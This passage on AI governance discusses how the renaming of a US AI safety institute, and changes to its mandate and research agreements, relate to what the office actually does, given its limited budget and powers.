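Dropping "safety" from the institute's name may have helped it survive and continue some of its safety work, including testing more models, by giving it a name that Republican officials could defend. Axios reported that the institute had narrowly escaped major cuts by Trump's cost-cutting team in early 2025 and was changing its identity while the administration worked out its AI strategy. Nobody involved has confirmed that the new name helped.

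New labels have had the clearest effects when they came with changes to a text that someone must follow. Removing "system autonomy" from the mandate gave staff one less reason to test for it, and cutting "AI fairness" from a research agreement could change what members studied. For the same reason, a task is better evidence of priorities than a title, and binding requirements and funding are better still. Deadlines are useful as evidence mainly after they pass, when people can check whether anyone met them. The office could do about as much under any of its three names, given its budget of $10 million a year, its lack of a permanent director and its lack of power to delay a release.
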